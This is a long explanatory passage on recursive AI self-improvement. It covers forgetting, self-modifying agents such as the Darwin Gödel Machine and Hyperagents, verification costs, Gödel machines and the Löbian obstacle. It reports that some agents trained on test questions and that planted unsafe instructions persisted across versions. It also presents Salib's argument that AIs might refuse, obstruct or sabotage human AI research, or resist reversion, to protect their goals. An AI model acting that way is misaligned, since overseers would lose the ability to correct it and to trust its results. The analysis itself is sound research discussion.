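Training can also make a model worse at problems it already solves. A neural network uses many of the same weights for different tasks, and training on a new task adjusts them to improve performance on that task. If the training data contains nothing from the old tasks, nothing corrects changes that harm performance on them. Researchers call a severe loss of old abilities catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to do sums with the number 1 and then sums with the number 2. It quickly lost the ability to do the first set.

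Models that update themselves have the same weakness. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that reads a passage, writes its own training material about it, and trains on that material so that it can later answer questions without the passage. As SEAL worked through a series of passages, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse. An AI that learned from its research this way might have to study its old results again.

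Changing fewer weights can reduce the damage. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a model new facts and tested it on separate general questions. After ordinary training, which changed all the weights, its score fell by 89%. They then used a network with a large internal table of memory entries and changed only the entries that the new facts used unusually heavily. The model learned as much, and its score fell by 11%. An AI that updated itself this way hundreds of times could still lose a lot.

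Replay is a simpler remedy, in which the trainer mixes old tasks with new ones. In each round of R-Quest, Li and colleagues reuse 10% of the examples that first taught the solver to reject flawed questions. Over the ten rounds, the solver's accuracy at judging questions rose from 64.8% to 72.9%. The researchers did not test R-Quest without replay, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from the old examples.

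Replay with GRPO works well because attempts at a problem the model always solves give no training signal, so they take computation but don't change the weights. If the model's success rate on an old problem slips to 90%, 57% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one failure, and training will begin to restore the skill. Bailey and colleagues get a similar effect with a different training rule. Their model attempts all 3,323 statements in every round but trains only on those it proves in at most half of its attempts, so a statement it has partly forgotten returns to training automatically. The number of statements it could prove within eight attempts rose steadily, and they saw no sign of catastrophic forgetting.

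That safeguard is practical with a few thousand problems. A general-purpose AI has far more skills to protect, and if the share of replay stays fixed, it practises each skill less often as the number of skills grows. If a round of training contains 10,000 problems and a tenth of them are old, the model can practise 100 earlier skills ten times each. With 10,000 earlier skills, it can practise only a tenth of them per round, so it may lose a skill several rounds before the training program detects the loss.

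## Do self-modifying agents keep improving in experiments?

Researchers can avoid this kind of forgetting by leaving a model's weights alone and letting an agent rewrite its scaffold instead. Most experiments on self-modifying agents do this, using much the same loop. The agent changes its own code, the new version attempts a set of test problems, and the system keeps that version if it does well enough. That version can then make the next change. Since changing code is programming, an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself.

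Whether a self-modifying agent keeps improving depends partly on how much of the system it can change. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "improver" for whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies the changes. In some experiments, people write the improver and it stays the same throughout, so the system can produce better agents without getting better at producing them. In others, the agent can also rewrite part of the improver.

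### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, ran an early version of the loop with GPT-4. They wrote a short improver that takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks GPT-4 for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Then they gave the improver its own code to improve. With I(t) as the improver after t rounds,

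I(t) = the result of running I(t−1) on the code of I(t−1).

An improver's score was the average score of the solutions it produced for a test problem. The problem was to infer a hidden rule about strings of ten 0s and 1s from examples, some of which were mislabelled.

With GPT-4, scores on new instances of the problem, averaged over five runs, rose over one to three rounds, but with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, they fell. One of the better GPT-4 improvers, from the fourth round, also beat the original on five problems that had not been used to develop it, though the gains varied a lot. It scored 75.1% against the original's 21.2% on a problem about logical formulas, but 22.1% against 20.6% on one about assigning facilities to locations.

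GPT-4 also re-derived some techniques that people had already published. Its training data ended in 2021, before these techniques and most other research on scaffolds appeared. A model with newer training data could have recalled them.

Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver that does better on the test problem is not necessarily better at improving itself. Their scores measure only how well it does on the test problem.

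### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent built on a language model can't in practice prove that a change to its own code is useful, as a Gödel machine must. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. They started with a simple coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round produced one new agent:

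1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents get a further 140.
5. The archive keeps every new agent that can still edit code, including those that score lower than their parents.

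An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children).

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents that the system has rarely used. An agent that scores 50% and has nine working children is about as likely to be picked as one that scores 20% and has none.

The researchers tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and feature requests from open-source Python projects. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and $22,000, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in its sample, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score of agents running on o3-mini rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The system had given itself tools for viewing selected lines and replacing selected text, and a procedure for making several attempts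 at a task and having a model pick the best.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed them one at a time. The Polyglot scores here are for a smaller sample of tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always continues from the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
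| Always picks the highest-scoring agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Removing the archive did the most damage. Without it, one bad change makes every later change harder, because the system can't go back to a better version. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents, in rounds 4 and 56. A system that kept only improvements would have ended that line before it reached the best agent.

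An archive saves the system from rebuilding earlier agents, but it doesn't prevent all repeated work. Each agent inherits code from a single parent, so a tool invented in one branch is missing from the others until they invent it too. This repetition has an advantage, because it gives the system more versions to choose from. When several agents tried to build a finer editing tool, their versions differed greatly in how much they helped.

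A version in which the starting agent made every change still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the agent getting better at modifying itself. This version cost about $10,000, or roughly $530 per point, compared with $730 per point for the full system. But its progress tapered off early, so spending another $12,000 on more rounds, to match the full system's cost, might have achieved little. The remaining 11 points are the evidence that self-modification helped. They come from single runs on SWE-bench, though three runs of the full system on Polyglot gave similar results.

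The finished scaffold can sometimes improve a later model's results without another two-week search. When the researchers switched the SWE-bench agent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, while the starting agent with the same model solved 19.0%. On Polyglot, however, the scaffold developed with o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

### Choosing the right parent

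*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's score on programming tests is an imperfect guide to its potential for further self-improvement. Its system instead judges an agent by its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50% of its tasks and its descendants average 45%, while agent B solves 45% and its descendants average 55%. B is the more promising parent, even though A scores higher.

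The system has to estimate these averages from limited tests. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how it uses Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate at random for each clade and expands the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so it can still be chosen. Wang and colleagues report that the system produced better agents than earlier methods did, in fewer hours of computing. An agent developed with GPT-5-mini and run on GPT-5 matched the best verified human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, another set of bugs from the same source.

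A better selection rule can't make up for a weak model. *HarnessX* (2026) applied one improvement loop to three models on 55 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The loop raised GPT-5.4 from 45% to a peak of 64%, and Claude Sonnet settled near 87%. Qwen3.5 peaked at 42% and made no lasting gains. The Self-Taught Optimizer had also failed with weaker models three years earlier, so the ability a model needs may depend on the task and the loop.

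### Agents that rewrite their improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns a failure into a proposed change. The agents could get better at carrying out these proposals but couldn't change how the system came up with them. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the code for solving tasks and the code for proposing changes into a single program, and the agent can edit all of it. The model, the tests and the rule for choosing parent agents stayed fixed.

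On Polyglot this made little difference. After 80 rounds the agent's score on the full set had risen from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers expected a larger effect outside programming, where getting better at a task doesn't make an agent better at editing code. They had agents work on two such tasks together for 100 rounds. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions, which are the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The median test scores from five runs were:

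| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Improver fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Archive removed | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Both the archive and the editable improver were clearly necessary here. But the zero scores exaggerate the difference. The starting agent scored zero on papers because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing that. The lead over the hand-adapted version could also be chance. The agents did at least make the adaptations themselves that a person had to make for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

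The agents built a memory, among other things, much as in Yudkowsky's example. In one run, the memory recorded that version 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, and that version 64 was better balanced. A later change made the agent accept 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%, compared with 61% for version 64. The agent noted that it had over-corrected and wrote clearer grounds for rejection. The memory helped it avoid repeating a failed change and combine two earlier successes.

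*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) lets the evaluators change along with the agents. Its search produces the checklists and acceptance standards that the evaluators use. This could keep the tests useful as the agents improve, but it makes progress harder to measure, because scores from before and after a change of standard aren't directly comparable.

### Repeating AI research that people have done

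All these agents run on a model that they can't change. But AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improved the training of the Gemini models it ran on. It has the models propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a way to make an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the training as a whole by 1%. This kind of self-improvement matters most for later generations, but the gain was small and the same saving can't be made twice.

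In other experiments, agents try to reproduce research that people have already done, so they have a known result to aim for. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is based on a competition to train a model like GPT-2 in the shortest time. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent gets the code behind one record and tries to match the next. It works either without help or with a hint, which ranges from an outline of the new code to a description like one in a research paper. Agents struggled even with detailed hints, so a written record of a discovery did not make it easy to reproduce, at least for the models of mid-2025. Claude's progress since then on Anthropic's test of speeding up training code suggests that newer models would do much better.

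The agents in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* had a broader task. They had ten hours to train a small model, straight from pretraining, to do well on a test. The starting model averaged 5.4% over three tests of maths and programming, while the fully trained version its developers had already released averaged 62.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 33.3% by itself. With a journal of its experiments, a library of skills and a second agent to review its results, it reached 48.6%, three quarters of the way from the starting model's score to that of the developers' version.

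The agents rarely changed their training method, and further tests in the study suggest this was probably not simply because they lacked information. The main agent adopted all 22 of the reviewing agent's suggestions for adjusting the current method, but none of its 21 suggestions for trying a different one. When a person chose another method before training began, the agent used it competently but then stuck to it, and repeated attempts that its own journal listed as failures. Asking the agent halfway through to reconsider had no effect unless the person named an alternative.

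The agent's gains shrank as it used more tokens. On school maths problems, it made about 90% of its gains in the first half of its token budget, and the remaining 11 million or so tokens added 2.1 points. Newer models did not obviously fix this. In preliminary runs, Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave erratic results or trained on the test questions.

### When self-modification has to level off

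Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, prove a simple result about when repeated revision must slow down. Let V₀ be the quality of the starting version, B the highest quality it can reach, and g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on the average gains in each round. The gains can't add up to more than the room available:

g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + … ≤ B − V₀.

If quality starts at 0.2 and can't exceed 1, the system could gain 0.1 in each of eight rounds and then stop. It could also gain 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1, and keep improving forever by smaller and smaller amounts. But it can't gain at least 0.1, or any other fixed amount, in every round forever, because quality would eventually pass any ceiling.

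The set of changes a self-modifying agent can reach determines how far it can improve. While that set stays fixed, the agent's gains must shrink towards zero. Steady gains require the set to keep growing, and even then the gains may shrink, because each addition may be worth less than the one before.

Applying this to an agent with frozen weights requires two more assumptions. The first is that rewriting its scaffold can make new changes possible. For example, the agent might write a script for testing code in isolation, then use it to check changes it previously couldn't. The second is that any given set of weights has a maximum quality that no scaffold can exceed. Together, these assumptions imply that an agent with a frozen model may improve steadily, or even speed up, for a while, but must eventually level off unless the model changes.

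Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues don't prove either assumption. The second is plausible, since a weak model often can't make good use of a better scaffold, but nobody knows how high the maximum is for a strong model. If it is very high, knowing that it exists would be little help in predicting the next few years. An agent that could train a new model would also no longer be limited by its old weights.

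Benchmark scores also can't exceed 100%, so they must level off even if the agent's ability keeps growing. Flattening scores therefore can't show whether the agent has run out of useful changes to make to itself or has too few problems left to solve on the test.

The paper's own experiments have this weakness. Agents had four rounds to fix each of 55 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, scored from 0 to 1. The average gains in rounds two to four were 0.156, 0.068 and 0.029 with Claude Sonnet, and 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033 with the weaker Claude Haiku. These shrinking gains fit the theory, but they could also have shrunk because tasks that were already solved counted as zeros and the unsolved ones were harder. The agents revised only their bug fixes, not their scaffolds, so the experiment covers only the case of a fixed set.

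Evidence from real projects is similarly unclear. About half of 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming contained more than one set of changes, and in 70% of those, the changes got smaller as the session went on. The same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools. People tend to make large changes first and then polish, so the decline needn't mean that an AI has reached a limit.

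If a system runs more copies and picks the best answer, the result is never better than the best copy can produce. A majority vote can do better, but only if the copies fail on different problems. On 23 of the 55 tasks in the SWE-bench Lite test, more than half of the 30 agents failed, and on some tasks all 30 did. The agents used only two models, both from one company, and Hall's community of machine scientists could have the same weakness.

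The Darwin Gödel Machine's results fit the theory fairly well. Progress tapered off early with a fixed improver and lasted longer when agents could modify themselves, as we would expect if the modifications let agents find changes they couldn't find before. But the modified agents may only have been faster at finding changes that the starting agent could also have found. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to distinguish these explanations, but haven't run it. It would hold the model fixed, add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, and measure how many tasks the agent can solve at least once in many attempts.

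### Rising scores and easier rounds

An agent's score can rise for many rounds while each improvement takes more work than the last, so rising scores alone don't establish recursive gain in Sunehag's sense. Two of the experiments measured something close to recursive gain.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change, so producing one working agent took about two attempts instead of three. Self-modification seems to have made the agents less likely to break themselves. But these are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether later rounds were easier than earlier ones. They also don't show whether the agents improved, since an agent that can still edit code isn't necessarily better than its predecessor.

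*Hyperagents* includes a more direct test. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks and had them improve an agent for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. They froze the improver so that only the grader could change over the 50 rounds. The original improver did not raise the median score. The evolved agents raised it from 0 to 0.630, close to the 0.670 of a grader designed by people. Transferring only the evolved improver gave a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.100 from transferring only the evolved task-solving code. The agents had become better at improving other agents, not just at their own tasks.

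This is good evidence for one step of recursive gain, with some reservations. The first grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so the test partly measured whether an improver could get past that problem. The test also gave both improvers the same number of rounds, but they may have used different amounts of computation.

The advantage didn't clearly build up further. In another test on the grading task, agents could rewrite their improvers throughout 200 rounds. Those that started with an evolved improver reached a median of 0.640, and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance. The agents that started from scratch had apparently worked out enough for themselves to catch up. Inheriting an improver saved rounds, but there is no firm evidence that it led to a better result. The inherited improver had already reached 0.630 in 50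 rounds while frozen, so four times as many rounds and the freedom to keep modifying it added only 0.010.

Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) similarly finds that no deployed system has convincingly shown open-ended improvement in its ability to improve, and that most self-improvement loops level off quickly. The published scores support both judgements. However, they come from systems with frozen models and tests with a maximum score, which would hide some kinds of continued progress.

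Counting rounds can also understate how much computation progress takes. The better agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine generally used more computation per task than the starting agent, so testing a new version took more computation as the agents improved. To show that improvement was getting easier, an experiment would have to give several successive versions an equally valuable improvement to make and record all the computation each one used, which none of these experiments did.

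## What has to be checked again after every self-modification?

Testing uses part of the computation in these experiments, and a real self-improving system would need to test much more. The Darwin Gödel Machine checked whether each new agent could do programming tasks and still edit code. A general-purpose AI has thousands of other abilities that a change to its code or weights could damage.

A change can do this damage even if it works as intended. Suppose an agent keeps dated notes. One function lists them from oldest to newest, and another finds the latest note by taking the last item on the list. The agent reads new notes most often, so it rewrites the first function to list the newest first. The second function now returns the oldest note, although its own code hasn't changed.

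Programmers look for such damage with regression tests, which repeat old successes after a change:

| Test | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The list starts with the newest note | Fails | Passes |
| The second function finds the latest note | Passes | Fails |
| A keyword search finds the right note | Passes | Passes |

An agent that ran only the first test would record the change as an improvement. If it runs all three, it can undo the change or repair the second function. After a repair, it has to run all three again, because the repair is also a change.

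### How the work of testing grows

If each change adds one ability and the system then retests all of them, as PowerPlay does in its simplest form, N changes take N(N + 1)/2 tests. Doubling the number of abilities roughly quadruples the number of tests. Abilities that work separately can also fail when combined, as the two functions did, and 1,000 abilities form 499,500 pairs.

PowerPlay's shortcut is to retest only what a change could affect. This is often practical for a scaffold, because a program can trace which functions depend on which. It is much harder for weights, since ordinary training adjusts nearly all of them.

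Testing several changes together also saves work, as long as most changes are sound. If one change in 100 is faulty, a batch of ten passes about 90% of the time. If one in ten is faulty, about 65% of batches fail, and the system has to split those batches to find the faulty changes.

Language models add a further difficulty because they sometimes fail at things they can do. A model that passes each of 100 tests 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of passing them all. To tell a broken ability from bad luck, the system has to repeat tests. The work of checking one change is therefore roughly

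abilities at risk × attempts per ability × work per attempt.

As an AI improves, it has more abilities to recheck after each modification, and the new ones tend to involve longer tasks. Running the tests in parallel can keep the wait short if there is enough hardware, but testing whether the AI can still manage a month-long project may take a month.

Liu and colleagues list rising validation costs among the possible limits on long-term growth. Their survey also describes experiments that show why tests must cover more than skills. In one set, updates that helped with the current task led to unsafe behaviour in later tasks. In another, researchers planted unsafe instructions in the benchmark that a self-modifying coding agent was learning from. Later versions kept the instructions even after the researchers switched to a clean benchmark, so a system that tests only its latest change can miss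 a fault it inherited.

### Proving that a change is useful

Tests sample a system's behaviour, so they can miss a fault. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design that requires a proof instead. The Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, runs two programs side by side. One works on the machine's task, and the other searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, what is known about its environment, and its utility, which is its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

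The proof searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof that

utility of switching now > utility of leaving the code as it is.

When the machine finds such a pair, it makes the switch, which may replace any part of its code, including the proof searcher. The machine only has to prove which utility is larger, not calculate either one exactly.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it may still find a better rewrite later. Suppose a machine has a million steps to live and earns one point per step. It finds a rewrite that takes 10,000 steps to install and doubles its earnings, but deletes the proof searcher. Switching would bring 990,000 × 2 = 1,980,000 points. If the axioms imply that by step 100,000 the searcher will have installed a rewrite that triples the earnings, waiting brings 100,000 + 900,000 × 3 = 2,800,000 points. The machine can't prove that it should switch now,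 so it keeps searching. This is why Schmidhuber calls the machine's changes globally optimal, given its axioms and its original search method.

In principle, the proof also replaces the regression tests. If a rewrite would destroy an ability that still earns rewards, switching has a lower utility, and the proof has to account for this loss as well as the rewrite's effects on all later self-modifications. The machine therefore needs to check each rewrite only once.

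All of this depends on the axioms being correct and the machine finding proofs in time. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine may have to pass up some useful changes. The practical limits are much stricter, because Schmidhuber's proof searcher is a form of Levin search, with the same potentially enormous constant factor, and nobody can write axioms that would let the machine prove that a change to billions of weights will make a model more useful.

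Engineers regularly adopt useful changes because the changes did well in tests, without a proof that they are useful. Schmidhuber therefore overstates his case when he says these limits should not worry us because, if a change has no proof of its usefulness, "then humans cannot do much either".

### Trusting a successor's proofs

Even an AI that was good at finding proofs would have trouble justifying a successor that also relies on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

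Suppose an AI takes an action only if it can prove, in a proof system T, that the action is safe. Before it builds a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T, it must prove that building it is safe. The AI can't predict everything the successor will do, since it would then have to do all the successor's thinking itself. It needs a general argument that the successor will do only what T proves safe, and that whatever T proves safe is safe.

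The problem is in the second half of this argument. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", T also proves S. So T can prove that conditional only for statements it can already prove. If T could prove it for every statement, T would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so the AI has no proof that its successor is safe.

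A stronger proof system can prove that a weaker one is sound. An AI could therefore build a successor that uses a slightly weaker proof system, and that successor could do the same, but each generation would be able to prove less than the last. Or the AI could stay in charge and check each of the successor's proofs before allowing it to act. This works because the AI's own proof system can confirm any particular proof, and checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding it. But the old AI would have to keep checking indefinitely and could never hand over control.

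The obstacle applies to agents that demand logical proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would trust their successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some first results on whether they would. They say that properties "tile" if an agent that has them has no reason to change them, so that they repeat over time like tiles on a floor.

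Their simplest theorem is about an agent that decides in advance how it will respond to every possible observation. Such an agent never gains by modifying itself if its rewards depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. Any behaviour that a modification would force on it could have been part of the original plan. But a real agent can't plan for everything, so it has to trust decisions it hasn't yet made.

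An agent that decides one case at a time can miss the best outcome. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and it forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes it will press red on the other occasion with probability p, it expects 5p dollars from pressing red and 10(1 − p) dollars from pressing green, so it presses red whenever p is above 2/3. It would do better to modify itself so that it always presses green.

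Demski and colleagues prove that an agent deciding case by case has no reason to modify itself if it faces no traps of this kind and several other conditions hold. One is that each modification changes the agent's response to only a single observation. Another is that the agent knows how good its future choices will be without knowing what they are. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They also note that no agent can learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

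Reasoning with probabilities removes the Löbian obstacle, but nobody has proved a theorem that covers a realistic agent with limited time to think. Such a theorem would help speed up self-improvement, because one proof about a design could cover a whole line of successors.

### Evidence instead of proof

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The system compares the old version with the new one on fresh examples and adopts the new one only if the evidence that it is better is strong enough. The test will occasionally be wrong, so the designer sets a limit on the chance that the system ever adopts a change that isn't an improvement.

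A fixed standard for each test would not keep to this limit. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 99.4%. One solution is to make the standard stricter each time. For a total limit of δ, the system can allow an error rate of

α = δ/(k(k + 1))

on the kth test. With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%, and these rates never add up to more than 5%.

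For an average improvement of μ, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, Wu and colleagues show that one of their tests will detect it with probability 1 − β if it uses more than

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

comparisons. With δ = 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, this gives:

| Improvement | Comparisons in the 1st test | Comparisons in the 100th test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points out of 100 | 2,000 | 4,500 |
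| 5 points | 8,100 | 18,200 |
| 1 point | 203,000 | 454,000 |

The hundredth test needs only a little over twice as many comparisons as the first. The size of the improvement has a much larger effect, because confirming an improvement one tenth the size takes 100 times as many comparisons. An AI that has already made its large improvements and is looking for small ones could need far more checking than before. Other tests may need fewer comparisons, but smaller differences are always harder to detect.

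In one experiment, Wu and colleagues had a program repeatedly adjust the settings of a method for numerical calculation. When the program adopted every change that looked good in a quick test, it accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. When promising changes also had to pass a stricter test, it never accepted one, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%. The stricter test required 8.9 times as many comparisons. On a version of the task that demanded more precise answers, the quick test made no mistakes, so the stricter test added computation without any benefit.

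Checking can also take a tiny fraction of the time spent on training. Wu and colleagues trained three versions of an image classifier for a total of about 70 minutes, and confirming that the best one was an improvement took 31 seconds of computation. In the next round, the best candidate scored 0.4 points higher during development but showed no gain on fresh examples, so the system rejected it. These checks covered only one ability, which the system could test quickly.

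Wu and colleagues also prove that a system with a fixed limit on lifetime errors eventually stops accepting changes if the strength of the evidence from any one test is capped. Suppose no result is ever more than 1,000 times as likely for a good change as for a useless one. Then a test with a false-acceptance chance of α accepts even a good change with a probability of at most 1,000α. If the α values for all tests add up to no more than the lifetime limit of 5%, the system accepts at most 1,000 × 5% = 50 changes on average. To accept more, it has to gather stronger evidence or take more risk.

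So the amount of checking needed usually grows with each generation. Checking once would be enough if a single proof covered all successors, and the amount would stay fixed per generation if the number of abilities, the size of the gains and the acceptable risk all stayed the same. None of these conditions is likely to hold in a system that keeps improving. But checking need not take up a growing share of the work. If the next generation needs three times as many tests but can run each with a fifth of the computation, checking takes 40% less computation than before.

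### Would an AI hold back from improving itself?

Some changes could affect what an AI is trying to achieve, and ordinary tests of ability would not reveal this. A Gödel machine may change its goals only if it can prove that the new ones are better by the standard of the old ones. An AI built from neural networks has no such safeguard. The alignment problem is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intended, and an AI that builds a successor faces the same problem with that successor.

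The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this would make many AIs hold back from improving themselves. If people should fear an AI that is more capable than they are and has different goals, he reasons, a less capable AI should fear it for the same reasons. He stresses that words such as "want" and "fear" describe only how a system would act.

Salib argues that an AI could give its successor the same training objective and still not pass on its goals, because training often instils goals that differ from the objective. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so the AI learned to collect every key it could find. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, it still collected more keys than it could use.

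Suppose people train an AI to make paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal, which is how it makes them. It trains a more capable successor on the same objective. The successor discovers that casting clips from molten metal is faster and comes to value casting. This is progress by the original objective but a failure for the first AI, because the successor will use the metal for something the first AI doesn't value. The first AI also can't copy its own goal into the successor, because that goal is spread over billions of weights that it can't interpret.

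Keeping a backup of the original AI may not help. Salib points out that an AI whose goals had changed would want to protect its new goals, so it would not want to return to the original version. The check has to come before the change and be very reliable. If each generation has a 99% chance of preserving the original goals, and later generations never recover lost goals, the chance that the original goals survive 100 generations is only 37%.

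Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor. In three of the six possible orders, it would improve itself without a pause. Salib expects one of the other three, in which the AI recognises the risk first, since most people can follow the argument but few can do AI research, and learns to align a successor last, since nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human-level ability, "at least if the AIs have any say".

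Claude already does much of the engineering for its own successors, on instructions from people who have decided to build them. An AI's reluctance would therefore slow progress only if the AI could refuse or obstruct the work. This doesn't refute Salib, who acknowledges that people could push ahead themselves.

### Reasons an AI might go ahead anyway

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues instead that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib accepts that greater ability is useful. The two disagree about whether that benefit outweighs the risk of a successor with other goals, and it could in several ways.

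An AI could improve without changing the part of itself that holds its goals, for example by writing better tools, tidying its notes, making its code faster or getting more hardware. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine with 100 years to live that spends the first ten building faster hardware. If its rewards are proportional to its speed, this increases its total reward as long as the new hardware is more than about 11% faster. Salib considers such improvements relatively safe for the AI but limited, and thinks people might notice an AI building a chip factory. He also warns that running much faster could change how an AI solves problems and, as a result, its goals. But the experiments with frozen models show that a better scaffold alone can help a lot, so an AI that refused to retrain itself could still improve for some time.

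An AI could also run more copies of itself, since exact copies start with the same goals. Salib replies that an AI might have learned to value only the metal that it bends itself, which would make every copy a rival. He expects such goals to be common because training usually rewards a system for its own results.

Alignment may also be easier for an AI than for people. Two networks trained in similar ways probably have more in common than either has with a human brain, so a successor's goals might be close to its predecessor's by default. The AI could also make many small changes and test each one. This is a serious objection to Salib's argument, which requires alignment to be about as hard for an AI as it is for people. His paper-clip example shows that a successor's goals could differ from its predecessor's, but it doesn't show that they usually would.

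Other AIs would not mind if their goals changed, even if they recognised the risk. Some may have no stable long-term goals to protect, and their developers could train them to help build whatever successor the developers choose. If some AIs hold back from self-improvement and others do not, the ones that care least about keeping their goals will improve themselves first.

An AI that waits for a solution to alignment before improving itself may also fall behind one that doesn't, just as companies and countries fear falling behind each other. Salib thinks AIs might cooperate better than people do, because they could show each other their code and there might be only a few of them at first. They might even sabotage human research to prevent the creation of more powerful AIs. But this cooperation would have to include every AI able to improve itself, and there would be more of them each time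 another developer caught up.

### Anthropic's delays in late 2026

People who build AI face the same choice between moving on and checking first. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

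The first measure is a one-off delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5% to 7% of six weeks. A company can evidently delay its largest training run by much more than this delays progress towards such capabilities, probably partly because research continues in the meantime.

The 14-day wait recurs with every model, so it matters more when models follow one another quickly. If a new model arrives every six months, the wait is about 8% of the interval. If AI research sped up so much that a new model would otherwise take only two weeks, the wait would double the time per generation. However fast research became, the wait would limit it to 26 generations a year.

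## What decides whether self-improvement speeds up or dies away?

A fixed wait limits how often new models can arrive, but it doesn't determine how much better each one is or how hard the next improvement will be. Economists have studied how discoveries in other industries affect later ones. A discovery can make later ones easier by providing better tools, or harder by leaving fewer easy ones to find. In AI research, a better model can also do some of the research.

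### The elasticity condition

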